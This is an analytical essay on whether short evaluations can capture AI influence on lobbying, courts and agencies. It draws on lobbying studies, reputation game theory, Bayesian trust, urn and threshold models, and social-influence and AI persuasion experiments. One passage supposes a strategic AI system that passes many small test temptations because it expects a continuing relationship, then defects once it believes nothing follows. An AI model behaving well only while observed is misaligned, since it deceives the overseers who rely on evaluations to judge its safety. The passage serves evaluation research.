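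Policy hadn't changed on almost seven in ten issues by the end of the first Congress. After four years it had changed on 41%, in most cases substantially. An evaluator who stopped at the end of the first Congress would have missed roughly a quarter of those changes. Even four years covered only part of the lobbying, since advocates had lobbied on 62 of the 98 issues for at least six years. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns had pushed their bill for a decade before Congress funded a small programme. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have gone back to the same issues to see whether the original winners are still winning.

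Resources predicted lobbying success poorly. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the rival sides on each issue across eight kinds of resource, and the side with more of a resource won between 45% and 56% of the time. The side with the bigger lobbying budget won on 52% of issues, and the side with bigger campaign contributions won on 47%. For individual advocates, no correlation between resources and success reached 0.10. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

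A well-funded campaign against the 3% federal tax on telephone bills failed even though the telephone companies had nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opponents. Their bill passed the House of Representatives in May 2000 with two votes against it. Senate leaders postponed it because they had other priorities, and the session ended before it could pass. When the next Congress met, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone, and the bill died in committee. Because the Senate's schedule caused the delay, more drafting or persuasion by the lobbyists might have made no difference.

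These results are relevant to AI because money buys working hours. If sides that could afford more staff and lobbyists won only about half the time, cheap machine labour might not raise the odds much either. But the researchers warn against concluding that resources don't matter. Groups commit more of them when opponents do, and among issues where policy didn't change, the two sides' resources correlated at 0.44. If both sides spend most on the hardest fights, a real benefit from spending can be hidden in the averages. On the few issues where resources were very unequal, policy changed in five of the 12 cases where supporters of change had far more, and in one of the seven where opponents did. A group that used powerful AI before its rivals could therefore win more often than the overall average.

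Existing policy may reflect earlier victories by wealthy interests. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the top tier of interest groups influence which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that this is compatible with the finding that total spending on the two sides cancels out, because a few entrenched groups can still usually get their way.

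Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. Support from committee chairs or senior department officials also correlated weakly with success, at 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the four measures. Lobbyists build these relationships over years, and one told the researchers that "my reputation is my most valuable asset". A lobbyist who returns to an office after a few months with a completely new argument can lose credibility. A persuasion test that scores each conversation separately would miss that loss of credibility, and might even give higher scores to a system that changed its argument every time.

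### Can the waits shrink?

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes that an agency may skip the proposal stage under certain exceptions to save time. One rule in the 2009 study, on ozone-depleting substances, appeared as a proposal and a final rule on the same day, but the FDA had spent 11 months preparing it. The agency decides whether to use a faster procedure, and opponents can ask a court to overturn a rule if the agency had no good reason to skip the usual steps. Courts can also act quickly, and one suspended the window-cord rule within about two months of the manufacturers' suit. That order kept the existing rules in place, whereas the petitioners needed a new rule to take effect.

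More staff can shorten a queue. Legal Newsline reported that judges in Harris County, Texas, ruled substantially faster on several important motions after the state created new courts. In county courts in England and Wales, the wait for larger claims fell by nearly 11 weeks in a year. Litigants can also sometimes shorten their wait by choosing a faster court. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) reports that the two fastest federal districts had median times to trial of 16.4 and 17.9 months in 2025. Even there, the invented campaign's 300 hours of work would make up less than a tenth of the total elapsed time.

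Filing cases in parallel raises the chance of winning more than it shortens the wait. Suppose a campaigner brings four cases, each with a 30% chance of success. If the cases are independent, the chance of winning at least one is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, but if all four raise the same question before the same court, it stays close to 30%. The NAACP ran cases in parallel, and *Brown* combined lawsuits from four states, but those cases could not rely on *Sweatt* until the Supreme Court had decided it.

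A campaigner with money can also hire people or buy companies that have already waited the necessary time, which can cut the delay from years to weeks. A company that acquires a licensed broadcaster gets its licences, trademarks and credit history at once, although the Federal Communications Commission must approve the transfer. Large American mergers generally also require a 30-day wait for competition review. A trade association can recruit members who have the right to sue, which is how WCMA got standing in the window-cord case. This is a serious weakness in treating $L$ as a safeguard when assessing AI risk, because a short test can show that an AI system has no standing of its own, but not what its operator could buy.

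Relationships are harder to buy. The side with more lobbyists who had recently been government officials won on 55% of the issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare the two sides, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even chance. The telephone companies recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, paid for the whole campaign and gained a more sympathetic public image. But the groups joined because they agreed with the goal, and they could have left. A person also cannot sell their years of residence to someone else.

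AI on both sides could reduce $L$ directly, because some of the time one party spends waiting is time another party spends working. Suppose that officials spend 6 of the 24 months in the invented campaign actively working, and that AI makes everyone ten times faster. The total would fall to $0.17 + 0.6 + 18$, or about 18.8 months, a saving of 27% instead of 6%. GAO found that agencies don't track staff time, so nobody can yet replace the made-up figure of 6 months with a real one.

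Parties that work faster could also lengthen the queue. Federal district courts received 18.8% more cases in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and their backlog grew by almost 60,000 cases while the number of judgeships stayed at 677. The courts' counts don't identify cases that people prepared with AI, so the increase could have an entirely different cause. But if AI makes filing easier and judges still read at human speed, cases will wait longer.

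## Formal models of reputation, trust and coalitions

Some delays let people learn whom they are dealing with, as when a lender watches a borrower's first six months of payments. Economists, mathematicians and sociologists have built simple models of this learning and of how early support attracts more support. The models use invented numbers, so they can't forecast a real campaign, but they can show when a short record is good evidence and when it is nearly worthless.

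### How an opportunist keeps a clean record

Suppose a chain store has branches in 50 towns. In each town, one after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows fighting loses money, fighting the first few rivals won't scare off the rest, even though it seems like a sensible strategy. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the chain will share the market, and the rival will open. Fighting in the 49th town can't change that, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

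*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) restored the intuitive answer by giving the rivals a small doubt. They think the chain probably loses money by fighting (a "weak" chain) but might benefit from it (a "strong" one). A weak chain now has a reason to fight, because sharing the market even once would prove its weakness and every later rival would open.

In their worked example, rivals start with a 10% belief that the chain is strong, and a rival gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war. Their formulas give this pattern:

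| Rivals left, including this one | Belief that the chain is strong | Does the rival open? | Chance that a weak chain would fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | No | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 78% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | Sometimes | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | Sometimes | 0% | 100% |

With 50 towns, the first 47 rivals stay out, and the 48th still puts the chance of a strong chain at 10%. Even if an early rival had opened by mistake and met a price war, the others would have learned nothing, because both kinds of chain fight at that stage. Rivals can learn which kind it is only in the last few towns. Even if they see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong, they stay out as long as more than ten of them remain.

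Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern under a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, the chain always loses money by fighting, but rivals suspect it might follow a fixed rule, such as fighting every time. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a player will give up more profit for a reputation if it can use the reputation more often and cares more about later profits.

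Kreps and Wilson suggest applying their analysis to labour negotiations, diplomacy and a firm's good name. An opportunist who wants to look honest is much like the weak chain. The stakes in their basic game are the same in every town, but if the stakes vary, the opportunist can stay honest until there is a lot to gain by cheating. Suppose a good name is worth 1 unit a quarter to a lobbying group that expects to use it for another 20 quarters. If the group values later income as much as present income, it would not cheat to gain 15 units but would to gain 25. An official who saw the group face only the smaller temptations would never see it cheat.

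An evaluator would have the same difficulty with an AI system that behaved strategically. A test lasting a few hours can include many small temptations, but resisting them is weak evidence that the system would resist a large one. The system has a reason to behave well if it treats the test as the start of a long relationship. If it believes that nothing follows the test, it lacks that reason, like the weak chain in the last town, and a single round can expose it.

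These results require a patient player. Suppose a town without a rival is worth 2 units to the chain and a price war costs it 1. Under Kreps and Wilson's conditions, a weak chain gives in to the first rival that opens if it values money in the next period at less than a third of money today. Every rival must also see all the earlier moves, and giving in once ruins the chain's reputation for good. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they made reputation easy to destroy, which makes it more valuable.

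Conflict reveals more about how tough each side is when both have a reputation to protect. In another version of the game, the chain faces the same rival repeatedly and neither knows how tough the other is. Weak players give up at random as their losses mount, so the longer a player keeps fighting, the more likely it is to be tough.

### Twenty clean checks

A less calculating opportunist slips up now and then, so each check provides some information. Suppose an official starts with a 10% belief that a group is reliable. A reliable group passes every check, while an opportunist passes each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the odds after $n$ clean checks:

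$$\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{opportunist})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{n}$$

Each clean check multiplies the odds by 1.25. The official's belief rises to 12% after one check, 25% after five, 51% after ten and just over 90% after twenty. Twenty checks take five years at one a quarter, but less than three weeks at one a day. The group and the evidence are the same in both cases, so how fast the belief rises depends on how often informative events occur. Kreps and Wilson found something similar when they split their game into more frequent rounds with smaller stakes. The outcome depended on how many chances the chain had left to show its toughness, not on how long each round lasted.

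This is good news for short evaluations, provided that the checks can catch an opportunist. The number of checks needed rises steeply as opportunists get better at passing them:

| Chance that an opportunist passes a check | Clean checks needed for 90% belief | Time at one a quarter | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 21 months | 1 week |
| 80% | 20 | 5 years | 20 days |
| 95% | 86 | 21.5 years | About 12 weeks |
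| 99% | 438 | 109.5 years | About 14 months |
| 100% | No number is enough | Never | Never |

The bottom row describes the weak chain in the early towns, where it behaves exactly as a strong one would.

Each daily check must also be as informative as a quarterly one. Twenty daily checks of the same injury database provide little more information than one. An evaluator can quickly check figures that already exist, but officials must wait until someone offers a compromise to find out whether a group will stand by it, and that may happen just twice in ten years.

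The example assumes that reliable groups never fail, so a single failure would end all trust. If reliable groups fail 2% of checks by accident, one failure cuts the odds that the group is reliable to a tenth of what they were. The group then needs 12 more clean checks to restore those odds, which takes three years at one check a quarter. A short test will often end before the first failure, and if a failure does occur, there is little time left to observe whether trust recovers.

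### Early luck in an urn

Reputation can also reinforce itself, since officials may rely on a group partly because their colleagues already do. Mathematicians study this kind of process with the Pólya urn, which *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) calls the simplest model of the rich getting richer.

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. A red draw might stand for an official relying on one group's figures, and a black draw for an official relying on a rival's. In every run, the share of red balls settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

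Now suppose that eight of the first ten draws are red, leaving nine red balls and three black ones. Mailler gives the distribution of the final share, a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls. The expected final share of red is 9/12, or 0.75, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9 \times 3}{12^2 \times 13}} \approx 0.12.$$

The standard deviation was 0.29 before the first draw, so ten draws have cut it by more than half. Red now has a 97% chance of ending up with the majority. *A note on Polya urns* (2025) proves that a colour that leads at the start has some chance of leading at every later draw. With nine red balls and three black, the chance that black never catches up is 93%.

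None of this helps to predict a second urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Each colour's expected share is still 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Similarly, an evaluator who watches the first months of a campaign might use statistical methods for early data to forecast how it will end, but the forecast wouldn't apply to the same group starting again in another country.

Mailler also describes a process with no feedback that produces the same pattern of results. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, keeps it secret, and then adds a red ball each time with that probability. The final share of red balls then reflects a quality that was fixed from the start. An observer who sees one sequence of colours can't tell which process produced it, however long the sequence is. Rerunning the process with the same actor would help, because a fixed quality would lead to the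 same share each time, while the urn's share would vary. Experimenters have done something similar with groups of people, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) cites one such study as evidence that cultural "winners" are unpredictable. A lobbying group has only one 20-year record, so that record can't show which process produced it.

Early luck lasts in the Pólya urn because each draw adds only the colour drawn. In another of Mailler's examples, every draw adds balls of both colours, and the share of red balls settles at the same value even if the urn starts with a million red balls and one black. Reputations might depend less on early luck if new officials regularly checked each group's work for themselves.

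### When one person's threshold decides the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many others have already made the same choice. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his main example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the second joins in, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows.

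In general, let $F(x)$ be the proportion of people whose thresholds are no higher than $x$. If a proportion $r_t$ has joined by round $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and recruitment stops when the proportion no longer changes.

The same calculation could describe 100 organisations deciding whether to sign a petition. The average threshold would be 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of average attitudes would barely distinguish them. The effect of persuasion would also depend on who was persuaded. In the second group, if one of the two organisations with a threshold of 2 agreed to sign after one other signature instead of two, the petition would gain 99 signatures. Lowering another organisation's threshold from 60 to 59 would add none. A component test that measured the average change in attitude would score both changes the same.

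Chance differences in who joins a crowd can have as large an effect as the one carefully chosen change in Granovetter's example. He calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with equal numbers of people at each threshold, more than half of them end with no rioters or one. Two cities with the same mix of people could therefore have very different histories. When thresholds instead follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the expected number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100 as the standard deviation passes 12.2.

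People in this model follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them make occasional mistakes, on average about 3% of the time, and drop out. At Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly. With mistakes, all of them did within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and participation kept spreading. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds.

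So a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a large group more predictable. It had much less of this effect in groups of ten, whose results still varied widely after 100 rounds. The nine window-cord petitioners were closer to that size, although their supporters and opponents made up a larger network. In the groups of 100, the results became slightly more varied before they converged, so an evaluator who stopped after a few rounds would have overestimated how unpredictable the final outcome was.

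Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and leaves their origins to other research, but much of lobbyists' work is changing preferences. When the Truckload Carriers Association came to support a speed-limiter rule, it may have changed its mind, or it may have been waiting until enough others supported the rule. A threshold model could fit either explanation.

### Learning from delayed reactions

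An actor building a reputation also has to work out which of its actions helped. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls this the influence attribution problem. In the paper's game, software agents meet in pairs. One decides how much to give the other, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the giver. Giving leaves the giver worse off at first, but future partners use these ratings to decide how much to give, so the reward for generosity comes later and from other agents.

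A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose each unit given costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to whoever receives it. Giving one more unit raises the giver's rating by 0.5, and each point of rating makes a later partner give 0.8 more. The return from each later partner is the product of these links:

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

The giver still has a net loss of 0.2 after meeting one later partner, but has a net gain of 0.6 after meeting a second. A test that ended after the first partner would score generosity as a mistake.

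The real problem is much harder because the chains of effects branch. A better rating changes how the next partner behaves, which changes that partner's own rating, and so on through the population. Standard training methods try actions and adjust to the total reward, which combines all these effects. Four such methods failed whenever success required treating partners differently according to their reputations. They learned to treat everyone the same, and in the main test two of them ended up giving almost nothing.

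Lin and colleagues' agent gets round this by modelling each of the others from their observed gifts and ratings. It replays past meetings inside those models, uses calculus to work out how a slightly larger gift would affect each link, and adds up the effects along every chain. This works only if the other agents' rules are differentiable, meaning that their responses change smoothly with what they observe.

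The agent earned 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would have given. When each pair met only once, so partners couldn't reciprocate directly, the figure fell to 79%. The agent could therefore learn a good deal from reputation alone, but repeated dealings with the same partners made its task easier.

These results suggest that delay is less of an obstacle than not knowing how observers will react. An evaluator with accurate models of the relevant officials might also estimate a long-term effect from a short test. But the other agents in the experiments followed fixed rules, and the learning agent could watch them many times. A campaigner may see a particular judge decide only one or two similar cases. The judge may also be replaced, as Chief Justice Vinson was after he died between the two *Brown* hearings.

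Lin and colleagues approximated yes-or-no decisions with smooth functions, and their method still worked in a game where players could only cooperate or not. The failure of the standard methods doesn't show that a language model would fail, because those methods started with randomly set networks that had no information about what ratings meant, whereas a language model has already learned about reputation from human writing. Lin and colleagues cite a separate study in which language models kept cooperation going by gossiping about one another.

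### From models to real institutions

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models for a real agency or legislature, and the results are sensitive to them. If the official in the trust example started with a 50% belief instead of 10%, 10 clean checks would be enough instead of 20. Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that small changes in the players' initial beliefs greatly affect play in their own work, and write that "nothing in the theory of games" will help an analyst choose those beliefs.

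Historical records don't always show why a company cut its prices. Milgrom and Roberts cite shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors in the early twentieth century, and similar behaviour that government lawyers later reported. The pattern fits their theory, but they concede that it is difficult to tell whether any company cut its prices to deter future entrants. Their model shows that this strategy can be rational, but not how often companies have used it.

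The models also keep the rules of the game fixed, while much institutional influence consists of changing them. The window-cord manufacturers could ask a court to strike down the rule, but the chain-store game doesn't include an option for a rival to ask a court to ban price wars.

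## Experiments that rerun the same social process

The Pólya urn shows that early luck can last, but not how much it matters among real people. A single record can't show whether luck or a fixed quality produced it. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) proves that even a large set of records over time has this problem. Whenever a model with fixed differences in ability fits the records, another model fits them equally well, one in which everyone starts out equal and past success leads to more success.

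An influential model of scientific careers multiplies each scientist's fixed ability by luck to predict how often other researchers will cite each paper. It fits the citation data well, which seemed to show that early success doesn't help later papers. Gelastopoulos and colleagues then built a model in which all scientists have equal ability and a scientist's past citations determine the expected number for the next paper. Its predictions were identical. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by running several copies of a process from the same starting point, keeping the copies separate, and checking whether the same contenders win each time.

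### Eight versions of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same social process in eight separate "worlds". Their 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. An independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned everyone else to one of the eight worlds, which all started with no downloads. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

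A song's success was its share of all the downloads in its world. The experimenters measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song takes everything. To measure unpredictability, they compared a song's share in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of downloads in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. If a song got 2%, 5% and 11% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 6 points.

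Songs' shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and they varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The experimenters ran the study twice, once with the songs in a randomly arranged grid and once with a list in order of downloads. With the ordered list, shares were more unequal and varied more between worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

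Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in the middle varied most in rank. A short test of quality might therefore rule out the weakest contenders but not pick the winner from the rest. Anyone who saw only one world could easily miss this uncertainty. Salganik and colleagues point out that people who know more about one another's choices appear to agree more, which makes success look predictable in retrospect.

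A later music market gave similar results, although its 2,930 participants differed considerably from the original ones in background and taste. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes another music market, with 12,207 participants. The experimenters showed some of them false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

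But early luck didn't always last. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the most appealing songs eventually recovered from the false counts. The paper also cites a reanalysis of the original market in which popularity moved closer to the independent group's preferences as downloads accumulated. An evaluator who stopped such a process early could overestimate how long the effects of early luck would last.

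### A head start at random

Rerunning a whole market takes thousands of people. An easier method is to give randomly chosen contenders an early success and compare them with the others. This shows how much a head start helps, but not the full range of outcomes the process could produce.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) used this method on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. Each comment randomly received a positive vote, a negative vote or neither. A positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

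A negative vote had no matching effect, because readers responded by correcting it. Good and bad luck therefore didn't cancel out, since the good luck tended to persist. The size of the positive effect depended on the topic and on whether readers saw the opinions of friends or enemies. The site's users also tended to vote up rather than down, so a more hostile audience, such as the supporters of a new advocate's opponents, might be less generous.

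In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave early success to randomly chosen recipients on four websites. They gave money to fundraising projects on Kickstarter, favourable ratings to reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. In each case, the recipients did better afterwards than those that got nothing. Kickstarter projects that received money were about twice as likely to attract further funding, according to the press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

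Larger gifts led to little more later success than smaller ones, and gifts had the most effect on those who started with very little. This is a reason to doubt that a small early advantage will keep growing until one contender dominates, although that advantage may still decide whether a contender gets started at all.

The petition result was also weaker than the others. The experimenters had added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions, and over two weeks these petitions gained an average of 2.32 more signatures, compared with 1.74 for the rest. That difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.079$), so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016) with 400 petitions of their own, all asking American state governments to reduce economic inequality by raising taxes. Each petition began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures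 from students and staff who supported it.

| Signatures at the start | Average later signatures | Excluding people who signed several of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The effect was statistically significant only in the right-hand column. Most later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions (one person signed 321) and probably weren't judging each one separately. Among the other signers, 54 extra early signatures raised the average by a third of a signature. Van de Rijt and colleagues estimated that a petition would need about 150 early signatures to gain one more.

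Early support mattered far less here than in Granovetter's example, where one extra signature could bring in 99 more. But the experiment tested only the effect of seeing more strangers' names. Popular petitions usually also get a more prominent place on the site, and supporters pass them to friends. The researchers expect a stronger effect when these mechanisms work together, and a coalition of well-known organisations would probably use all of them.

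### One postcard dealer, eight names

Reputation is harder to assign at random because it takes time to build. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues therefore worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who also co-wrote the study. His eBay score, the number of satisfied buyers minus dissatisfied ones, was above 2,000. He opened seven new accounts and sold similar batches of postcards under the old name and the new ones, with the same service.

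The dealer matched the batches in pairs and used a random device to choose which batch in each pair to sell under his established name. Over 12 weeks and 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% less to 19% more. Under the established name, 63% of batches sold, compared with 56% under the new names.

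Because the dealer's skill and goods were the same under every name, the experiment isolates the value of his name better than an ordinary comparison of sellers could. But it doesn't fully separate his reputation from the trust buyers had gained through their own earlier purchases. Known earlier customers accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established seller's batches but only 11% on the new sellers', so some of the extra 8.1% may have come from that trust.

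The new accounts earned up to 17 positive ratings each during the experiment, but these had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Anyone testing a new seller for 12 weeks might have concluded that reputation had no value. The study could detect a benefit in 12 weeks because it used a reputation that already existed. An evaluator could submit equally good work by an AI system under the names of an established organisation and a new one, with the consent of everyone involved. The comparison would estimate the value of the established name, but it wouldn't show whether the system could earn that kind of reputation itself.

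In a smaller follow-up, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings. Sellers without negative ratings sold 16 of 35 batches and sellers with them sold 14, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers arguably had reason to care, since in earlier eBay data, new sellers with one neutral or negative rating had problems on 2.5% of later sales, compared with 0.7% for those without. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers looked only at the overall score, where one complaint barely showed. An official in the Bayesian trust model would have reacted strongly to the same complaint, so how quickly a reputation suffers also depends on what observers check.

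### The music market with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues reran the music market in 2026 with AI agents instead of people. They tested 13 language models on 48 new songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. For each model, they created an independent group of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each. In every world, agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Half of the worlds listed the songs in random order, and half listed them by popularity. Each agent had an invented background and musical tastes, chose four songs to read and decided which to recommend.

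Most models followed the crowd more than people had. Their recommendations moved about nine times as far from the independent group's choices as people's had when the songs were in random order, and about four times as far when the songs were listed by popularity. For most models, outcomes also varied more between worlds than in the human experiment, although outcomes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people's when the songs were listed by popularity. The comparison with people is rough because the songs and tasks differed.

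The first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices in the same world better than the songs' independent appeal did. This held for all 13 models with the ordered list and for 12 with random order, but for people only with the ordered list. The AI agents were also less able than people to correct a misleading start.

A researcher who used these models to stand in for officials might therefore find more path dependence than a real agency would have. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, while officials differ in training, interests and experience. The more capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was already more than a year old when the results appeared, so newer models may herd even less. But they wouldn't necessarily react as people do.

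### How many runs an evaluator needs

One run mixes the actor's skill with the luck of that run. Suppose that each AI system in a comparison has a fixed skill, with variance $\sigma_S^2$ across systems, and that luck adds variance $\sigma_L^2$ to each run. If the evaluator averages $n$ independent runs per system, the share of the differences in scores that reflects skill is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2/n}.$$

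If luck has twice the standard deviation of skill, skill accounts for only 20% of the variance in results from a single run. Averaging over four runs raises that share to 50%, 16 runs to 80% and 36 runs to 90%.

Each run has to repeat the whole process, including the other participants' reactions. METR's repeated attempts at each task show how consistent an AI system is, but the tasks contain no officials or allies who could react differently next time. Adding participants to one run can't replace additional runs, because participants influence one another. Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 people to produce eight separate histories for each version of their music market.

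An average can also hide the result that matters most. For example, suppose two hypothetical AI systems try to win support for a proposal. One gains two percentage points in every run, while the other gains 100 points in 2% of runs and nothing in the rest. Their average gain is the same, but only the second system ever wins complete support. An evaluator who tested the second system only once would miss that outcome 98% of the time, and would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Evaluators should report the whole distribution of outcomes, including how often the extreme ones occurred.

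Researchers can't run a real regulatory campaign 149 times. Gelastopoulos and colleagues suggest looking for chance events that give some contenders an advantage and measuring what happens afterwards. For example, many American courts assign judges at random, so a researcher could compare groups that drew a sympathetic judge early with groups that didn't. This would help estimate the effect of an early win, but it wouldn't show how one group's campaign would have gone with different luck.

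### From websites to courts, agencies and parties

The website experiments are good evidence that early success can cause later success, but their percentages probably don't apply to institutions. Users of these sites often need a shortcut. As National Geographic pointed out in its coverage of the 2014 experiments, nobody evaluates every project on Kickstarter. A judge has to consider the arguments in each case and usually explain the decision, so judges should be less likely to follow the crowd. Courts also have a kind of feedback that the music market lacked. Lower courts must follow precedents set by higher ones, so an early ruling can bind judges who would otherwise have decided differently.

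Research grants offer a closer comparison with agencies. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of applicants who fell just above or below the cut-off for a grant and so were probably of similar quality. The narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. Winners had more resources for new applications, and some losers stopped competing. A test that ends with the first decision can't detect this kind of effect, and neither could the music market, where each person took part only once.

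Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which supporters of rival political parties switched sides on policy issues from one run to another, depending on early choices. A party's position on a new issue may therefore depend partly on who spoke first. Switching is probably harder for party leaders, who have voting records to defend and donors to keep.

An institution's rules can matter as much as who takes part. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under different rules. Changing only the rules altered the results by amounts comparable to large differences between families of AI models. To measure how much early luck matters in a public comment process, an evaluator would need to rerun the process with the same rules about who can comment, when they can comment and whose comments they can see.

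## Persuasion and relationship experiments with later follow-up

The music-market and petition experiments tracked what happened to songs and petitions, but not whether the people who chose them kept the same opinions. A campaigner who wins over an official in March may still need that official's support in September, when the agency decides. Most tests of AI persuasion measure people's views just before and just after a conversation. A few research teams have measured the same people again weeks or months later and found that most of the immediate effect had disappeared, though some usually remained.

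### Asking the same people again

In a recontact design, researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control group, measure their attitudes, and survey them again later. The share of the effect that remains is

$$\frac{T_2 - C_2}{T_1 - C_1},$$

where $T$ and $C$ are the average attitudes in the persuaded and control groups, 1 means straight after the conversation and 2 means at the follow-up. Suppose both groups start at 50 on a 100-point scale. Straight after the conversation, the persuaded group is at 60 and the control group still at 50. A month later they are at 56 and 53, perhaps because of something in the news. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 3, so 30% remains. Without a control group, the researchers would have counted 6 points.

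People who don't return can distort this figure. If 60 of 100 people come back and have kept half their change, the researchers will report that 50% remains. If the other 40 have lost all of it, the true figure is 30%. Researchers can check whether return rates differ between groups, give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones, or assume that everyone who didn't return went back to their old view.

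Faded effects are also harder to detect. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect that has shrunk to a third of its original size takes about nine times as many people to detect with the same confidence. Yet follow-up surveys nearly always have fewer participants than the original experiment.

### One month after a chatbot conversation

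The largest of these projects is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most effective of eight instructions to the model was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people's views 27% more than the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

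One month after the first experiment, the researchers resurveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Among those who answered, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. This estimate covers only GPT-4o. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by almost 16 points, and those effects may fade at a different rate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Support for the bot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained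 a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

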